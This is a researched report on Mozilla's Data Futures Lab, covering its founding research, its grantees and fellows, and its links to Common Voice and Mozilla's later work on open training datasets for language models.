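# Mozilla's Data Futures Lab and its links to Mozilla's other data and AI work

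## Mozilla's data and AI work when the Lab began, 2017 to 2021

The Mozilla Foundation ran the Data Futures Lab from 2021 to 2024. The Lab funded and advised projects that give people and communities more control over data about them. The Siegel Family Endowment (2024), which helped fund the Lab, reported that it made grants, held meetings and built coalitions. The Lab aimed to produce tools for problems that many such projects share, such as how people can donate their own data.

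Several other Mozilla programmes dealt with data and AI in the same years. Common Voice is a speech dataset that volunteers record and check. The Mozilla Fellows are researchers, engineers and activists whom Mozilla funds for a fixed term. Trustworthy AI is Mozilla's programme for AI that is accountable and leaves people in control. Advocacy staff pressed for data rights, the legal rights to see, move or delete data about oneself. Work on open datasets for language models came later. The Lab shared staff or money with some of these programmes, and little more than a common aim with others.

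"Mozilla" refers to more than one organisation. The Mozilla Corporation makes the Firefox browser, and its parent is a nonprofit, the Mozilla Foundation (Mozilla, 2020). The Lab belonged to the Foundation from the start, unlike Common Voice.

The Mozilla Foundation's *What do we mean by the terms we use?*, the glossary that the Lab used, defines data governance as the rules and processes for collecting, accessing, controlling, using and sharing data, including who has the power to decide. Data stewardship means that an intermediary looks after data, or rights over it, on behalf of the people it comes from or concerns.

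### Common Voice and DeepSpeech

Common Voice began in 2017 to address a shortage of recorded speech for building speech recognition models. An accurate model then needed about 10,000 hours of recordings, as Kathy Reid, a technologist who has worked on the project, recalled in a 2026 interview with State Library Victoria. Few developers outside the large companies could pay for that much. Mozilla's machine learning group had the same problem while building DeepSpeech, an open-source program that turns speech into text. Mozilla's *A Journey to &lt;10% Word Error Rate* explains that the group launched Common Voice with Mozilla's Open Innovation team to create a free speech dataset big enough to build products with.

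Mozilla released the first DeepSpeech model and the first Common Voice dataset together in November 2017. The dataset held some 400,000 recordings from 20,000 speakers, or around 500 hours, according to TechRadar's *Mozilla’s new open source model aims to revolutionize voice recognition*. That is a twentieth of Reid's figure, so the first model probably owed much of its accuracy to other recordings. Common Voice seems to have mattered more for languages that previously had hardly any recordings. M. Belkacem, who organises Kabyle-speaking volunteers, credited Common Voice and DeepSpeech with the language's first speech-to-text model.

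The method has changed little in outline since the early releases. *The Common Voice data ecosystem*, a blog post from January 2021, sets out five steps:

1. Volunteers translate the website, about 600 fragments of text, into their language. At 95% the language can go on the site.
2. Volunteers submit and check short sentences for other people to read aloud. A language needs at least 5,000 of them before recording can start.
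3. Contributors read the sentences into a microphone, one at a time.
4. Other contributors listen and compare each clip with its sentence. A clip needs two reviewers before it counts as valid or invalid, and recordings usually arrive faster than reviews.
5. Mozilla publishes a separate dataset for each language, with the valid, invalid and unreviewed clips, and splits it into portions for training and testing a model.

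The second step can be the hard one because many smaller languages, unlike English, don't have much copyright-free text. *Inside the Crowdsourced Quest for Inclusive Voice AI* (Link, 2020) describes a German student who donated a whole novel, or 11,000 sentences, but most contributions were much smaller.

The text must be free of copyright because Mozilla releases Common Voice under CC0, a Creative Commons instrument by which a rights holder gives up copyright claims. Anyone, including a start-up, a university or Google, may then use the work for any purpose. When version 2.0 came out in February 2019, with 18 languages and almost 1,400 hours of speech, Mozilla explained its choice of CC0 in Creative Commons' words, which Mycroft's *Mozilla Releases the Common Voice 2.0 Dataset* quoted: others could then "freely build upon, enhance and reuse the works".

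Common Voice releases its data under CC0, so the text it takes in must be CC0 too. Its *Community Playbook* says that contributors cannot add copyrighted text unless the owner signs a waiver. When Mozilla approached Tatoeba, a volunteer collection of example sentences, Common Voice could not use the sentences because their licence required credit to the author. Mozilla gave Tatoeba an award to help it make suitable sentences available.

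### How far the community governed Common Voice

The Foundation later cited Common Voice as an example of a data commons, a shared pool of data that typically comes with "a high degree of community ownership and leadership". The term "community-governed" partly fits the project. Volunteers decided whether their language joined, since nobody else would translate the site for them. They also chose most of the sentences and judged the recordings. Mozilla chose the licence, set the thresholds, checked bulk imports of text for copyright, and ran the platform and the releases.

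The limits showed in August 2020, when Mozilla reorganised and laid off staff. A day after the announcement, Jane Scowcroft told volunteers in *Mozilla Org Wide Updates* that the platform was going into maintenance mode, with no new features and no community manager. Mozilla was considering whether to move the project to the Foundation or find it another home. In the notice, Scowcroft did not invite volunteers to make that choice. One volunteer offered to organise the moderators, but wrote that they would still need "a connection to someone who really can decide things". Another pointed out that the community could always fork the project (copy it and continue independently). The open code and CC0 data made this a real option and some check on Mozilla, but it gave volunteers no vote in Mozilla's decisions, so "community-built" is the safer description.

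In its objectives for 2021, the Mozilla Foundation planned to "take over stewardship" of Common Voice and to document how a data commons built by citizens can work. By the middle of that year the project had a community manager again, and Hillary confirmed the transfer in *Common Voice Update*, attributing it to "organisational changes". The transfer should therefore not be read as a plan to unite Common Voice with the Lab. Still, staff saw that Common Voice suited the Foundation. Scowcroft had mentioned the Foundation's interest in alternative data governance when she listed it as a possible home for the project.

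In 2021 Common Voice also received $3.4 million from the Gates Foundation and the German and British governments' development bodies to support the collection of speech in Kiswahili, according to Mozilla's *What we do beyond our products*. The Lab had different funders, which the Mozilla Foundation's *Data Futures Lab* lists as Siegel, Luminate (a philanthropic organisation) and Mozilla itself.

### Data governance in the Trustworthy AI programme

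Mozilla set out its trustworthy AI programme in a white paper, *Creating Trustworthy AI*, in December 2020. A little over two years earlier, it had started a project to decide where to focus its efforts for a healthier digital world, and it chose trustworthy AI. The paper starts from problems with how companies develop AI, including that only a handful have the resources to do it and that they often rely on invasive collection of people's data.

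The Mozilla Foundation's chapter, *Building New Tech and Products*, calls for "building blocks" that developers can use to make more responsible AI. These include open datasets, new forms of data governance, and technical methods such as federated learning, which trains a model across many people's devices so that the raw data never leaves them. Europe's data protection law, the GDPR, works through the rights of individuals. The Foundation wanted data governance to include legal structures that also let people act as a group, because a body that represents many people can negotiate with a company, or enforce their rights, in a way that one user can't.

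This makes data governance one component among several. But in the conclusion, the Mozilla Foundation named it first among the areas where Mozilla itself would work. Mozilla would fund people around the world who were prototyping collective models, which is effectively the Lab's job, though the Foundation didn't call it that. Mozilla would also build its own open tools, starting with DeepSpeech and Common Voice. The Foundation gave the two strands a common purpose but did not suggest that either would supply the other. A few weeks later, Mozilla's *Next steps on trustworthy AI* listed better data governance as one of three themes for 2021, along with transparency and bias.

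The idea of the Lab was by then about a year old. The Mozilla Foundation's *MoFo 2020 OKRs* (2020), a draft of its goals from February 2020, lists it as "Data trust lab + pilots", a group of experts with a fund for pilot projects. The draft also sets a target of raising $3 million for data stewardship, mentions four fellows already working on the subject, and raises the possibility of Mozilla one day becoming a data steward itself.

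### The founding research

The Mozilla Foundation's weekly plans (2020) show that its fellowships staff discussed grants for the Lab in the summer of 2020 while its research team, Mozilla Insights, was finishing a set of studies to guide the Lab.

The first study, *Shifting Power Through Data Governance* (Van Geuns and Brandusescu, 2020), defined the field by describing seven approaches: data cooperatives, commons, collaboratives, trusts, fiduciaries, Indigenous data sovereignty and marketplaces. These overlap, and a single project can combine several. Van Geuns and Brandusescu reviewed more than 250 texts with Insights. They presented data governance as "a building block toward a trustworthy AI ecosystem", and the white paper later counted new forms of data governance among its own building blocks.

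A data cooperative pools the data of its members, who often own the organisation and control it by vote. Driver's Seat, an American cooperative, belongs to drivers who work through apps such as Uber. They combine their driving data to learn things about their work that the companies don't share. When the cooperative sells data to city agencies, it shares the profit with the drivers.

In a data trust, a trustee manages data or data rights for a group and has a legal duty to act only in that group's interest. The trustee could bargain with companies for the whole group. In theory this is perhaps the most attractive of the seven, but people at Mozilla had evidently not settled what counted as a data trust. Van Geuns and Brandusescu had trouble finding one. They offered OpenCorporates, a database of companies that a trust oversees, and admitted that it "does not neatly fit". Three months later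 the white paper named UK Biobank, a charitable company whose trustees manage genetic data from half a million people, as an existing trust.

Data commons were the type used most often in practice. Wikipedia and OpenStreetMap, a map of the world made by volunteers, are examples, as is Common Voice. The rules of different commons can vary widely, including on who may use the data and for what.

The researchers expected less of this work than the title of their study might suggest. They answered "No" to the question of whether existing projects were a credible challenge to the surveillance economy. They wrote that they did not know whether alternative data governance was the answer, but they thought it was worth trying.

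*Alternative Data Governance Approaches* (Baack, Maxwell and colleagues, 2020), a second study, looked for actual projects. Its team, which included researchers from several world regions, gathered about 110 initiatives. Because the terms were so unsettled, the team sorted projects by their characteristics rather than by what they called themselves, according to the Mozilla Foundation's *Who is Innovating?* Insights found little sign that the theories had caught on outside Europe, Canada and the United States. In a third study, Keith Porcaro imagined ways in which data projects could go wrong.

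The last of the founding studies asked what builders, the people who make such projects, needed from their supporters. Abazajian (2021), in *An Ecosystem Study of Alternative Data Governance*, compiled a list of 114 supporting organisations and interviewed about 20 organisations, builders included, between November 2020 and January 2021. Most supporters did research or policy analysis. Only a few gave legal help, although a trust or a cooperative can hardly start without it. The Mozilla Foundation drew three recommendations from the study: the Lab should

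- support rules for safe experiments with data,
- fund shared infrastructure such as legal templates and data formats, and
- keep Indigenous-owned and local initiatives in view.

The evidence for these recommendations is weaker than the figure of 114 suggests. Of the 21 organisations on Abazajian's list of participants, 16 were in North America or Europe. She learned about public demand mostly from the builders, who have an interest in believing in it, and she acknowledged that her aim of advising the Lab had probably shaped her questions. The second recommendation was also not entirely new to the Lab, since the Foundation's objectives for 2021 already included an "Infrastructure Fund".

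### Launch and division of roles

Sources give two starting dates for the Lab, 2020 and 2021, and both are defensible. The Foundation presented it publicly with the research in September 2020 and announced the first grantees that December. Foundation staff later wrote in the Mozilla Foundation's *Four organizations rethinking our data economy* that they had launched it in 2020. Internally, though, the Lab was still a trial version. The Mozilla Foundation (2020) had called it the "Data Futures (Proto)Lab" in July 2020, and its objectives for 2021 were to "fully launch" it and hire staff. The official launch took place in March 2021 at the Mozilla Festival, the Foundation's annual gathering. The programme entry, Mozilla Festival's *Mozilla Data Futures Lab Launch* (2021), lists J. Bob Alotta, the Foundation's vice-president for global programs, and Martin Tisné of Luminate as panellists.

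Alotta was also responsible for "Modeling Good Data Stewardship", the objective under which the Foundation grouped most of this work in 2021. Common Voice made a dataset. The Lab funded outside builders and brought them together. Kasia Odrozek, who had led the Insights research, was in charge of building up the Lab's group of participants. Insights continued to supply research, and fellows advised the Lab's grantees directly. Mathias Vermeulen led the policy work on collective data rights, which was to include Lab grantees who would test existing laws on behalf of workers and consumers. The Foundation's campaigners had mostly worked on other issues, such as election misinformation and Amazon's Ring cameras.

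Common Voice and the Lab shared an objective, but the Mozilla Foundation reported them under different categories in its tax filing for 2021. It listed Common Voice under movement-building, with its consumer privacy guide, and the Lab under fellowships and awards. Common Voice also counted towards a separate objective, on bias in AI, because most commercial voice datasets leave out most of the world's languages.

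## Fellows, grants and data rights, 2021 to 2023

By June 2021, Champika Fernando was leading the Lab and its first three grantees were at work. Worker Info Exchange helps people who drive for apps such as Uber get data about themselves. Consumer Reports, an American consumer organisation, was building an app for privacy requests. Signalboost let activists send encrypted messages to large groups.

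### Cohorts, grants and calls

The Lab took in projects in yearly cohorts and gave each cohort a theme so that people with similar problems could learn from one another. The theme for 2023 was data donation, in which people hand over data about themselves for a purpose they support. Mozilla's *We're supporting five new projects building crowdsourced datasets for the public good* (2023) reports 105 applications from 31 countries. The five winners got up to $100,000 each, along with mentoring, help with publicity and training in data ethics. The Lab applied the theme loosely, since DataKind, one of the five, planned to map broadband access in the United States from existing data. The four projects of 2022 had also received $100,000 each, according to DT Next's *Mozilla adds 4 privacy-centric organisation to Data Futures Lab*.

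Infrastructure grants were separate and paid for things that other projects could reuse, such as a technical standard or a licence. The Mozilla Foundation lists 12 cohort places and eight infrastructure grants:

| Year | Cohort | Infrastructure grants |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | Consumer Reports (Permission Slip), Signalboost, Worker Info Exchange | Consumer Reports (Data Rights Protocol) |
| 2022 | Digital Democracy, Driver's Seat, PLACE, The Drivers Cooperative | Te Hiku Media |
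| 2023 | DataKind, OONI, Posmo, Tattle, Tidepool | Data Nutrition Project |
| 2024 | None | Data Provenance Initiative, Data Science Law Lab, FLAIR, Fundación Vía Libre, Imperial College London |

This matches the total of 20 funded projects in Siegel Family Endowment's *Building a Human-Centric Data Economy*, although Consumer Reports holds two of the 20. The Lab's open calls received 383 submissions, and roughly one in nineteen was funded. The Lab gave out $1.5 million between 2021 and 2024, of which the 2022 and 2023 cohorts alone could account for $900,000.

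Staff wanted the help that came with a grant to matter more than the money. One grantee, Signalboost, had to store the phone numbers of everyone on a channel to run its anonymous service, and a leak could endanger subscribers who were activists. Mozilla's *A Data Futures Lab Update* describes how a Mozilla security engineer worked with the team on encrypting the numbers. Other grantees had a formal mentor and sessions on shared problems such as fundraising.

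The Lab also reached people it did not fund. It held three showcases, and 323 registered members took part in its 19 community calls. GhanaNLP, which makes software for Ghanaian languages, presented at the 2023 showcase in Kenya but isn't on the list of funded projects, so an appearance at a Lab event is weak evidence of a grant.

These totals come from the Lab and one of its funders, and they measure the Lab's activity rather than its effects. Siegel Family Endowment acknowledged that the Lab's effect on the wider field was hard to quantify.

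### The fellows attached to the Lab

The Mozilla Foundation names four fellows who were attached to the Lab and on hand to support its cohorts.

Anouk Ruhaak, a fellow in 2021 and 2022, designed and promoted data trusts and other models of data governance. Sylvie Delacroix, a professor who works on law and ethics, was a fellow in 2021 and studied how to design computer systems for situations that involve moral judgement. Richard Whitt, also a fellow in 2021, founded GLIAnet, a project for an internet in which trustworthy fiduciaries act for users. Data trusts and fiduciaries were two of the seven approaches that the Lab's founding research had described.

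Brandi Geurkink, who created Mozilla's YouTube Regrets campaign about the videos YouTube recommends, became a senior fellow in 2022. When the Lab announced its data donation cohort the next year, she spoke for it alongside the Lab's program officer, Miguel Morachimo. YouTube Regrets had relied on donated data, so her experience was probably directly relevant to the cohort's work.

The Foundation did not match names to projects, so it is harder to tell how each fellow helped particular grantees. For example, Worker Info Exchange planned a data trust for workers while Ruhaak was a fellow. Data trusts were certainly her subject, so she likely advised the project, but this doesn't establish that she did.

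### The Common Voice fellows

Mozilla placed four other fellows with Common Voice in East Africa. They had the same title as the Lab's fellows but a different job, which was to build up a speech dataset and the community around it. Mozilla's *Common Voice* sets out their tasks:

- Kathleen Siminyu, an AI researcher from Kenya, supported the Kiswahili dataset and built models to transcribe speech for use in farming and finance.
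- Britone Mwasaru, who had run technology at a community hub in Mombasa, worked on voice technology for people whose first or preferred language is Kiswahili.
- Rebecca Ryakitimbo brought in speakers of different ages, genders, regions and accents.
- Remy Muhire developed partnerships and advised on open datasets in several languages.

Their work also raised governance questions. In Mozilla's podcast episode *Lend Me Your Voice* (2023), Siminyu explained that volunteers often asked whether they would be paid, and that Common Voice did not pay them. She also worried about who gained from open data. African start-ups had told her network that investors saw little reason to back them once a large company's model covered the same language. Some people in the network were asking whether to license datasets so that local start-ups could use them but big companies couldn't, a restriction that Common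 Voice's CC0 terms rule out.

A few people connected this group with the Lab. Siminyu had worked with Masakhane, a network of researchers on African languages, and Masakhane presented at the Lab's showcase in Kenya. The best evidence is a biography on NVIDIA's website of EM Lewis-Jong, the director of Common Voice. *EM Lewis-Jong* lists the Lab and the Mozilla Technology Fund, another Mozilla funding programme, among the bodies Lewis-Jong had served as a technical adviser, but gives no dates or duties. It does not show that Common Voice helped to choose the Lab's grantees or supplied them with data.

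### One request through Permission Slip

Consumer Reports used its place in the cohort to develop Permission Slip, an app that sends privacy requests to companies. The California Consumer Privacy Act, in force since January 2020, lets people see their data, have it deleted or stop its sale. It also lets them appoint an "authorized agent" to make these requests for them, and Consumer Reports took on that role.

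Suppose that a user wants a shop to stop selling her data. Consumer Reports' *How does Permission Slip work?* describes what happens:

1. Before the first request, she confirms her email address and phone number and signs an agreement that makes Consumer Reports her agent.
2. She taps "Send Request", and the app emails the shop with her request and proof of the agreement. If the shop accepts requests only through a web form, staff fill it in for her.
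3. The shop may contact her to check her identity.
4. Staff follow the request and mark it as fulfilled, or tell her that the shop has rejected it or that it can't be completed.

Much of this is manual work. To automate the exchange, Consumer Reports also created the Data Rights Protocol, which the Lab supported with an infrastructure grant. *Data Rights Protocol* (Rix, 2023) gives an example in which the agent's software sends a short structured message with the user's name and email address, the applicable law and the right she is using. The agent signs the message cryptographically. A shared directory holds the agent's public key, so the software that handles privacy requests for the shop can check who sent the message before the shop acts on it. Both sides can then track the request's status and deadline in a common format.

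The identity check matters most for access requests, in which the company sends back a copy of the customer's data. An impersonator would receive what Consumer Reports' *Securing a Common Protocol for Consumer Data Rights Requests* calls an "identity theft packet". Access was hard to obtain. Consumer Reports had earlier helped 104 people send 208 access requests, and Rix reports that companies fulfilled 51 and denied 38. The outcome of 111, more than half, was unknown.

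Permission Slip ended up handling requests for companies to delete people's data or stop selling it, although the Lab had also hoped for something more collective. According to Mozilla's *Want to work on data governance?*, Consumer Reports was looking in 2021 for designers to imagine consumer data cooperatives in 2030. Such a cooperative needs its members' data to pool, and these requests don't supply any.

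The app did find users, and by May 2026 it had handled nearly 5 million requests, according to Consumer Reports' *Permission Slip’s Next Chapter with DeleteMe*. That total includes rejected requests, and one person could generate a great many. The paid version, introduced in 2024, automatically contacted more than a hundred data brokers, companies that trade in personal data. Consumer Reports explained in *Reflections on Two Years of Operating an Authorized Agent Service* that it needed the income partly because requests still took so much human work.

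In May 2026 Consumer Reports announced that it was transferring the app to DeleteMe, a privacy company. California already had a free tool that did part of the app's job. Since January 2026 the tool has let residents send one deletion request to every data broker registered in the state, and more than 242,000 had signed up by the time Robinson+Cole published *A Compliance Wave is Coming*.

The protocol developed more slowly. A group of 12 organisations launched it in October 2021 and released version 1.0 in January 2025, when Consumer Reports (2025) said that four of them had built it into their systems. Later that year it passed a test in live systems, but Consumer Reports both sent the requests, through Permission Slip, and received them, through software from OneTrust, a privacy technology company. The partners still had to agree on rules for running the network, the step that Consumer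 Reports said would allow wider adoption.

### Worker Info Exchange and the drivers' data

Worker Info Exchange also makes requests on other people's behalf, but it asks for the data itself. A driver who loses an account or sees fares fall usually can't tell how the company's software reached the decision. Europe's GDPR gives drivers a right to a copy of their data and protects them against certain fully automated decisions. Worker Info Exchange collects drivers' authorisations, sends requests in batches and goes to court when a company refuses. It planned to use a mass request to prepare for a worker-led data trust.

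The main legal fight took place in Amsterdam, where Uber has its European headquarters. In March 2021 the district court ordered Ola, a rival of Uber, to reveal more about the data behind suspensions and wage penalties, as UK Human Rights Blog's *The providers of ‘Ride Hailing apps’ and their drivers* (2021) explains. Mozilla reported the rulings as a success for its grantee, Worker Info Exchange, and said the court had confirmed the group's right to make requests on drivers' behalf. The Lab can take only limited credit, because the Ola case has a 2020 court number and was probably under way before the Lab announced its first grants in December 2020.

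The drivers won more on appeal in April 2023. In one case they had asked Uber how it matched them with passengers and set prices, and Uber had sent only a general description of their data as a PDF. The court found that Uber had wrongly refused the requests and that a PDF was not a machine-readable format, according to WageIndicator's *April 2023* (2023). Uber had one month to comply or pay a penalty. Uber had also argued that people reviewed its automated decisions. According to the summary in Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* (2023), the judges called these reviews "only a symbolic act" and rejected trade secrecy as a reason to withhold relevant information. In October the court found that Uber had not complied and ordered it to pay €584,000.

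The right of access worked, but it took years of litigation and a company could still delay. A more basic difficulty is that drivers need to know something about a company's systems before they can work out what to ask for. Business &amp; Human Rights Resource Centre's *The Netherlands* noted this problem even after the appeal.

In 2026 Worker Info Exchange went from seeking access to workers' data to seeking compensation for workers. Its international arm filed a collective claim in Amsterdam over how Uber sets pay and allocates work, covering about 241,000 drivers in the EU and the UK. Economists paid by the claimant used driver data to estimate that affected British drivers had lost an average of £5,300 a year since 2021, according to TaxiPoint's *Uber faces collective action over dynamic pay*. This is close to the collective use of data that Worker Info Exchange had been discussing when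 the Lab funded it. Uber rejects the claim and says it does not adjust the price of a trip to an individual driver's behaviour, according to the Irish Examiner's *Uber drivers launch European class action over ‘soulless’ and ‘scary’ AI algorithm*.

The claim is separate from the fine of nearly €825 million that the Dutch data protection authority imposed on Uber a few weeks earlier, also over automated decisions. *Automated decisions* (2026), from the French regulator CNIL, traces the fine to a complaint by a French human rights association.

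### The Drivers Cooperative

The Drivers Cooperative, from the 2022 cohort, took another route. Its drivers own a ride-hailing company in New York and share its profits. (It is separate from Driver's Seat, the data cooperative in the same cohort.)

Erik Forman, a co-founder of the cooperative, found that drivers cared less about owning their data than people in other Lab projects did. The data wasn't especially sensitive, and as far as Forman could see, the large companies had not tried to sell it. Drivers worried about income and keeping their jobs. The Lab helped the cooperative show them how both depended on data, which the big companies use to set fares and pay. Collective governance therefore meant controlling an algorithm more than a dataset. In a pilot, the cooperative changed its payment system to guarantee drivers $30 an hour before expenses. It also set up an elected board to settle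 customer disputes and trained some drivers as data analysts.

It grew from about 5,000 drivers in 2022 to more than 9,000 by 2024. Those figures give little indication of how much the drivers earned through it, and Siegel Family Endowment doesn't say how many drivers the pilot covered. Signing up drivers had been easier than running the technology, which Forman described doing "without anything close to adequate resources." Forman called the whole project a prototype.

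Posmo, a Swiss cooperative in the 2023 cohort, is closer to what the Lab's founding research meant by a data cooperative. People contribute records of their movements, and an ethics board checks each request from a city, university or other buyer. Part of the income goes to the cooperative, which can share it among contributors. With the Lab's support, Posmo published its ethical criteria and also had to change how it collected data.

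### Mozilla's own campaigns

RegretsReporter was a browser extension through which YouTube users donated data about the videos the site recommended to them, so that Mozilla could study the recommendation system. Mozilla did not need a court or a reply from YouTube to get this data. But an extension can only record what users see, so it could not capture the fraud scores or pay calculations that the drivers wanted, which a company keeps on its own servers.

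\*Privacy Not Included, Mozilla's buyer's guide, rates gadgets and apps on how they treat personal data, so that shoppers can avoid the bad ones before a company has any of their data.

The Mozilla Foundation listed both on the Lab's website as "related projects", along with Common Voice, and introduced them as evidence that Mozilla's efforts on data went beyond the Lab. The list shows a common aim, but not that the Lab ran or paid for any of them. Geurkink did have a part in both the Lab and RegretsReporter. When Mozilla announced the 2023 cohort, it presented RegretsReporter and Common Voice as earlier experiments in data donation.

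The Creative Media Awards were on the same list but were more closely linked to the Lab. Mozilla (2021) announced that it would run that year's round in partnership with the Lab and offered artists and technologists a total of $250,000, in awards of up to $30,000, for work that reimagined how society governs data. Fernando set out the questions for applicants. The twelve judges included Ruhaak, a fellow from the Lab, and Siminyu, a fellow from Common Voice. Applicants could use the Common Voice dataset but did not have to.

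## Open datasets for language models, 2024 and 2025

Most of the Lab's early grantees dealt with data that a known company held about known people. An Uber driver, for example, could ask the company for a copy of their data. Generative AI made such requests harder because developers train language models on text from millions of websites, and the people who wrote it seldom find out. According to Mozilla Foundation's *Show Us the Data*, the Lab held its 2024 programme of talks because models such as ChatGPT rely on people's data without their knowledge or consent, and those people get no credit or share of the profits.

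The change of direction had started in 2023 with a new call for the Infrastructure Fund. The Mozilla Foundation argued in the call that large datasets are at the core of all AI, and offered to fund new data licences and tools that find bias in datasets, manage consent or anonymise data. Ideas could get up to $10,000, projects in development $25,000 and projects already in use $50,000.

The Data Futures Lab's 2024 Infrastructure Fund drew more than 250 applications from 54 countries, and the Lab announced five awards on 13 March 2024, according to Mozilla Foundation's *The Data Futures Lab welcomes its 2024 Infrastructure Fund awardees* (2024). It was the Lab's most popular round, with about two-thirds of the 383 submissions to all its open calls.

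Two of the five projects, the Data Provenance Initiative and First Languages AI Reality, worked directly on training data for language models. Among the other three, Imperial College London was building a toolkit to check whether synthetic data, which a model generates to stand in for real records, still exposes the people in those records. Fundación Vía Libre in Argentina was collecting local stereotypes to test language models for discrimination, and the Data Science Law Lab in South Africa was designing a data licence.

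### The Data Provenance Initiative

The Data Provenance Initiative is a group of volunteer researchers, several of them at MIT, who trace where training datasets come from. They began with datasets for fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on examples such as questions paired with good answers. People often copy and repackage these datasets, so a developer who downloads a bundle may not know who made the data or what terms apply to it.

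*The Data Provenance Initiative* (Mahari, Chen and colleagues, 2023) audited 1,858 datasets from 44 popular collections and recorded each dataset's languages, tasks, topics, original text source, creators, date and licence. The Lab's figure for the number of datasets is more than 2,000, probably because the catalogue had grown.

The licences took the most work. Annotators first gathered the licence information shown for each dataset on GitHub, Hugging Face and Papers with Code, three sites where people share code and data. They then looked for a licence that its creators had given to the data itself, and noted whether it allowed commercial use, required credit, or required adapted versions to keep the same terms. If a dataset had several licences, they applied the strictest.

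The three sites showed no licence for 69% to 72% of the datasets. The annotators' search cut that to about 31%. On each site, 16% to 29% of the datasets had too permissive a label, often because someone had mistaken the licence on a project's code for the one on its data. A start-up could therefore check the label and still build a product that broke the authors' terms. The group published its results in the Data Provenance Explorer, a tool that lets developers filter datasets by licence.

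This audit appeared in October 2023, five months before the award, so the Lab was backing an established project. The grant is more closely connected with the group's next study, *Consent in Crisis* (Longpre, Mahari and colleagues, 2024). Its acknowledgements name the Infrastructure Fund as a supporter of the initiative and thank Stefan Baack of Mozilla Insights for his advice.

The researchers wanted to know how many websites still let AI developers collect their text. A site can use a file called robots.txt to ask crawlers (programs that gather web pages) to leave some or all of its pages alone, but the request has no legal force. The researchers took 14,000 web domains whose text was used in three public training datasets, C4, RefinedWeb and Dolma, and used an internet archive to see how each site's robots.txt file and terms of service had changed between 2016 and April 2024.

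In mid-2023, about 1% of the text in the three datasets came from sites that completely blocked an AI crawler. By April 2024, that share had risen to between 5% and 7%. Among the largest sources, many of them news sites, the share rose from under 3% to between 20% and 33% in a year. Terms of service restricted far more of the text, about 45% in C4, although most crawlers ignore them.

These figures overstate what any one developer lost, because Longpre and colleagues counted a site as restricted if it blocked even one of several organisations. Across C4's largest sources, sites closed about 26% of the text to OpenAI's crawlers but only 4% to Meta's. Some of the difference was probably accidental. For instance, 4.5% of sites blocked crawler names that Anthropic did not recognise as its own, but left the crawler it used unblocked. Longpre and colleagues recommended a system in which site owners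 state which uses they accept instead of listing every company.

Even a better signal for website owners would leave many people without a say. For example, a forum's owner writes the robots.txt file that covers its users' posts. The Lab had set out to give control to the people data comes from, and such a signal would only partly do that.

### First Languages AI Reality and the speaker series

First Languages AI Reality (FLAIR) has almost no data to start from. Speech recognition for a new language typically takes hundreds of hours of recordings, and some Indigenous languages have barely a dozen native speakers, most of them old, according to *First Languages AI Reality* by Mila, an AI research institute in Quebec. FLAIR planned to use the Lab's grant to work with one community, ask its speakers for only about 500 phrases, and then publish its code and a manual for other communities. Indigenous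 students also helped build an app that communities can use to record their own speech, as described in the talk *Reclaiming Indigenous Voices*.

FLAIR started with Makah and Kwak'wala, two languages of the Pacific Northwest. *Prospects and pitfalls in using Artificial Intelligence (AI) for Algonquian revitalization* (Running Wolf and Running Wolf, 2024) describes agreements that keep the rights to the data within the community. FLAIR's tools are open to everyone, but under such agreements the recordings need not be. Common Voice, by contrast, released its recordings under CC0, which lets anyone use them.

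The Lab's 2024 speaker series opened in January with Shayne Longpre and two colleagues from the Data Provenance Initiative. In February, Cullen Miller of Spawning presented tools that help artists find out whether a training dataset contains their work and opt out. Three legal experts spoke in March, according to Mozilla Foundation's *March DFL Speaker Series*. The Lab scheduled EM Lewis-Jong and Gina Moape of Common Voice for May. Common Voice was reconsidering its use of CC0, and the two were asking contributors about alternatives. The Lab scheduled the founder of the Data Science Law Lab for June.

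Siegel Family Endowment counted the series among the Lab's achievements, reasoning that the speakers and participants were now in touch and could collaborate. This is modest evidence, but several of them did meet again that June.

### The Dataset Convening

On 11 June 2024, Mozilla and EleutherAI, a nonprofit AI research group, brought 30 researchers and practitioners together in Amsterdam for the Dataset Convening. In 2020 EleutherAI had released the Pile, a popular training dataset that included unlicensed text. It was now preparing a successor, the Common Pile, made only of openly licensed and public domain text. Leading AI companies were arguing that good language models need copyrighted material, but Mozilla wrote after the event that it refused to believe this.

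The resulting paper came out in January 2025. Baack, Biderman and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Best Practices for Open Datasets for LLM Training*, sort datasets into three tiers of openness:

- **Tier 1:** The builders disclose their sources and processing steps, so that someone else could make a very similar dataset. An example is mC4.
- **Tier 2:** Anyone can also download the finished dataset, as with Dolma.
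- **Tier 3:** Anyone may also use, change and share the dataset and everything in it, for any purpose. The Common Pile was to be an example.

Dolma's open licence covers only the collection, because its compilers can't license text that belongs to other people. People often miss this and put Dolma in the wrong tier.

A single web page can mislead in a similar way. Suppose a magazine publishes an article under ordinary copyright and illustrates it with someone else's photograph. The photograph is under CC BY, a Creative Commons licence that allows reuse with credit, so the page links to that licence. A program looking for open text finds the link and keeps the article, which nobody has licensed. The reverse can also happen, when a blogger licenses her own text but borrows the picture. Baack and colleagues knew of no automated way to tell which part of a page a licence covers.

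Kandpal, Lester and colleagues (2025) dealt with this largely by hand in *The Common Pile v0.1*. They searched 52 snapshots of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, for Creative Commons markers. They then checked the 1,000 domains with the most text and kept only those where a Creative Commons licence applied to all the content. That removes the magazine article, presumably along with many properly licensed pages on sites where the licence didn't cover everything.

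It does not fully solve "license laundering", in which someone reposts a copyrighted work under a false open licence. Because of this risk, the builders left out YouTube-Commons, a set of video transcripts that the convening had used as a case study. Evidently, even supporters of open data disagreed about how much checking was enough.

### Seven principles and a conflict

Baack and colleagues propose seven principles for people who build open datasets:

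1. Help smaller developers compete, so that a few companies don't control language models.
2. Document and share every step, so that others can reproduce and audit the dataset.
3. Reduce harm, and let people state whether and how others may use their data.
4. Cover more languages and cultures.
5. Give something back to the people and institutions that supply the data.
6. Work with organisations that have relevant experience, such as Wikipedia and libraries.
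7. Keep the data usable and available for the long term.

The third and fifth are closest to the Lab's purpose. Under the fifth, Baack and colleagues call for ways to give communities and creators more power than a yes-or-no signal such as robots.txt allows. They also define data governance much as the Lab's glossary does, and accept that some datasets should restrict access, citing FLAIR's work as an example.

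The second and third principles can conflict. Suppose a dataset contains a writer's essays and she asks the builders to remove them. If they agree, a team that trains a model on the new version can't be sure whether its results differ from earlier ones because of its method or because of the missing text. If the builders keep the old version online for comparison, they haven't removed the essays. Even if they delete it, other people may have copies, and the deletion doesn't change models already trained on it.

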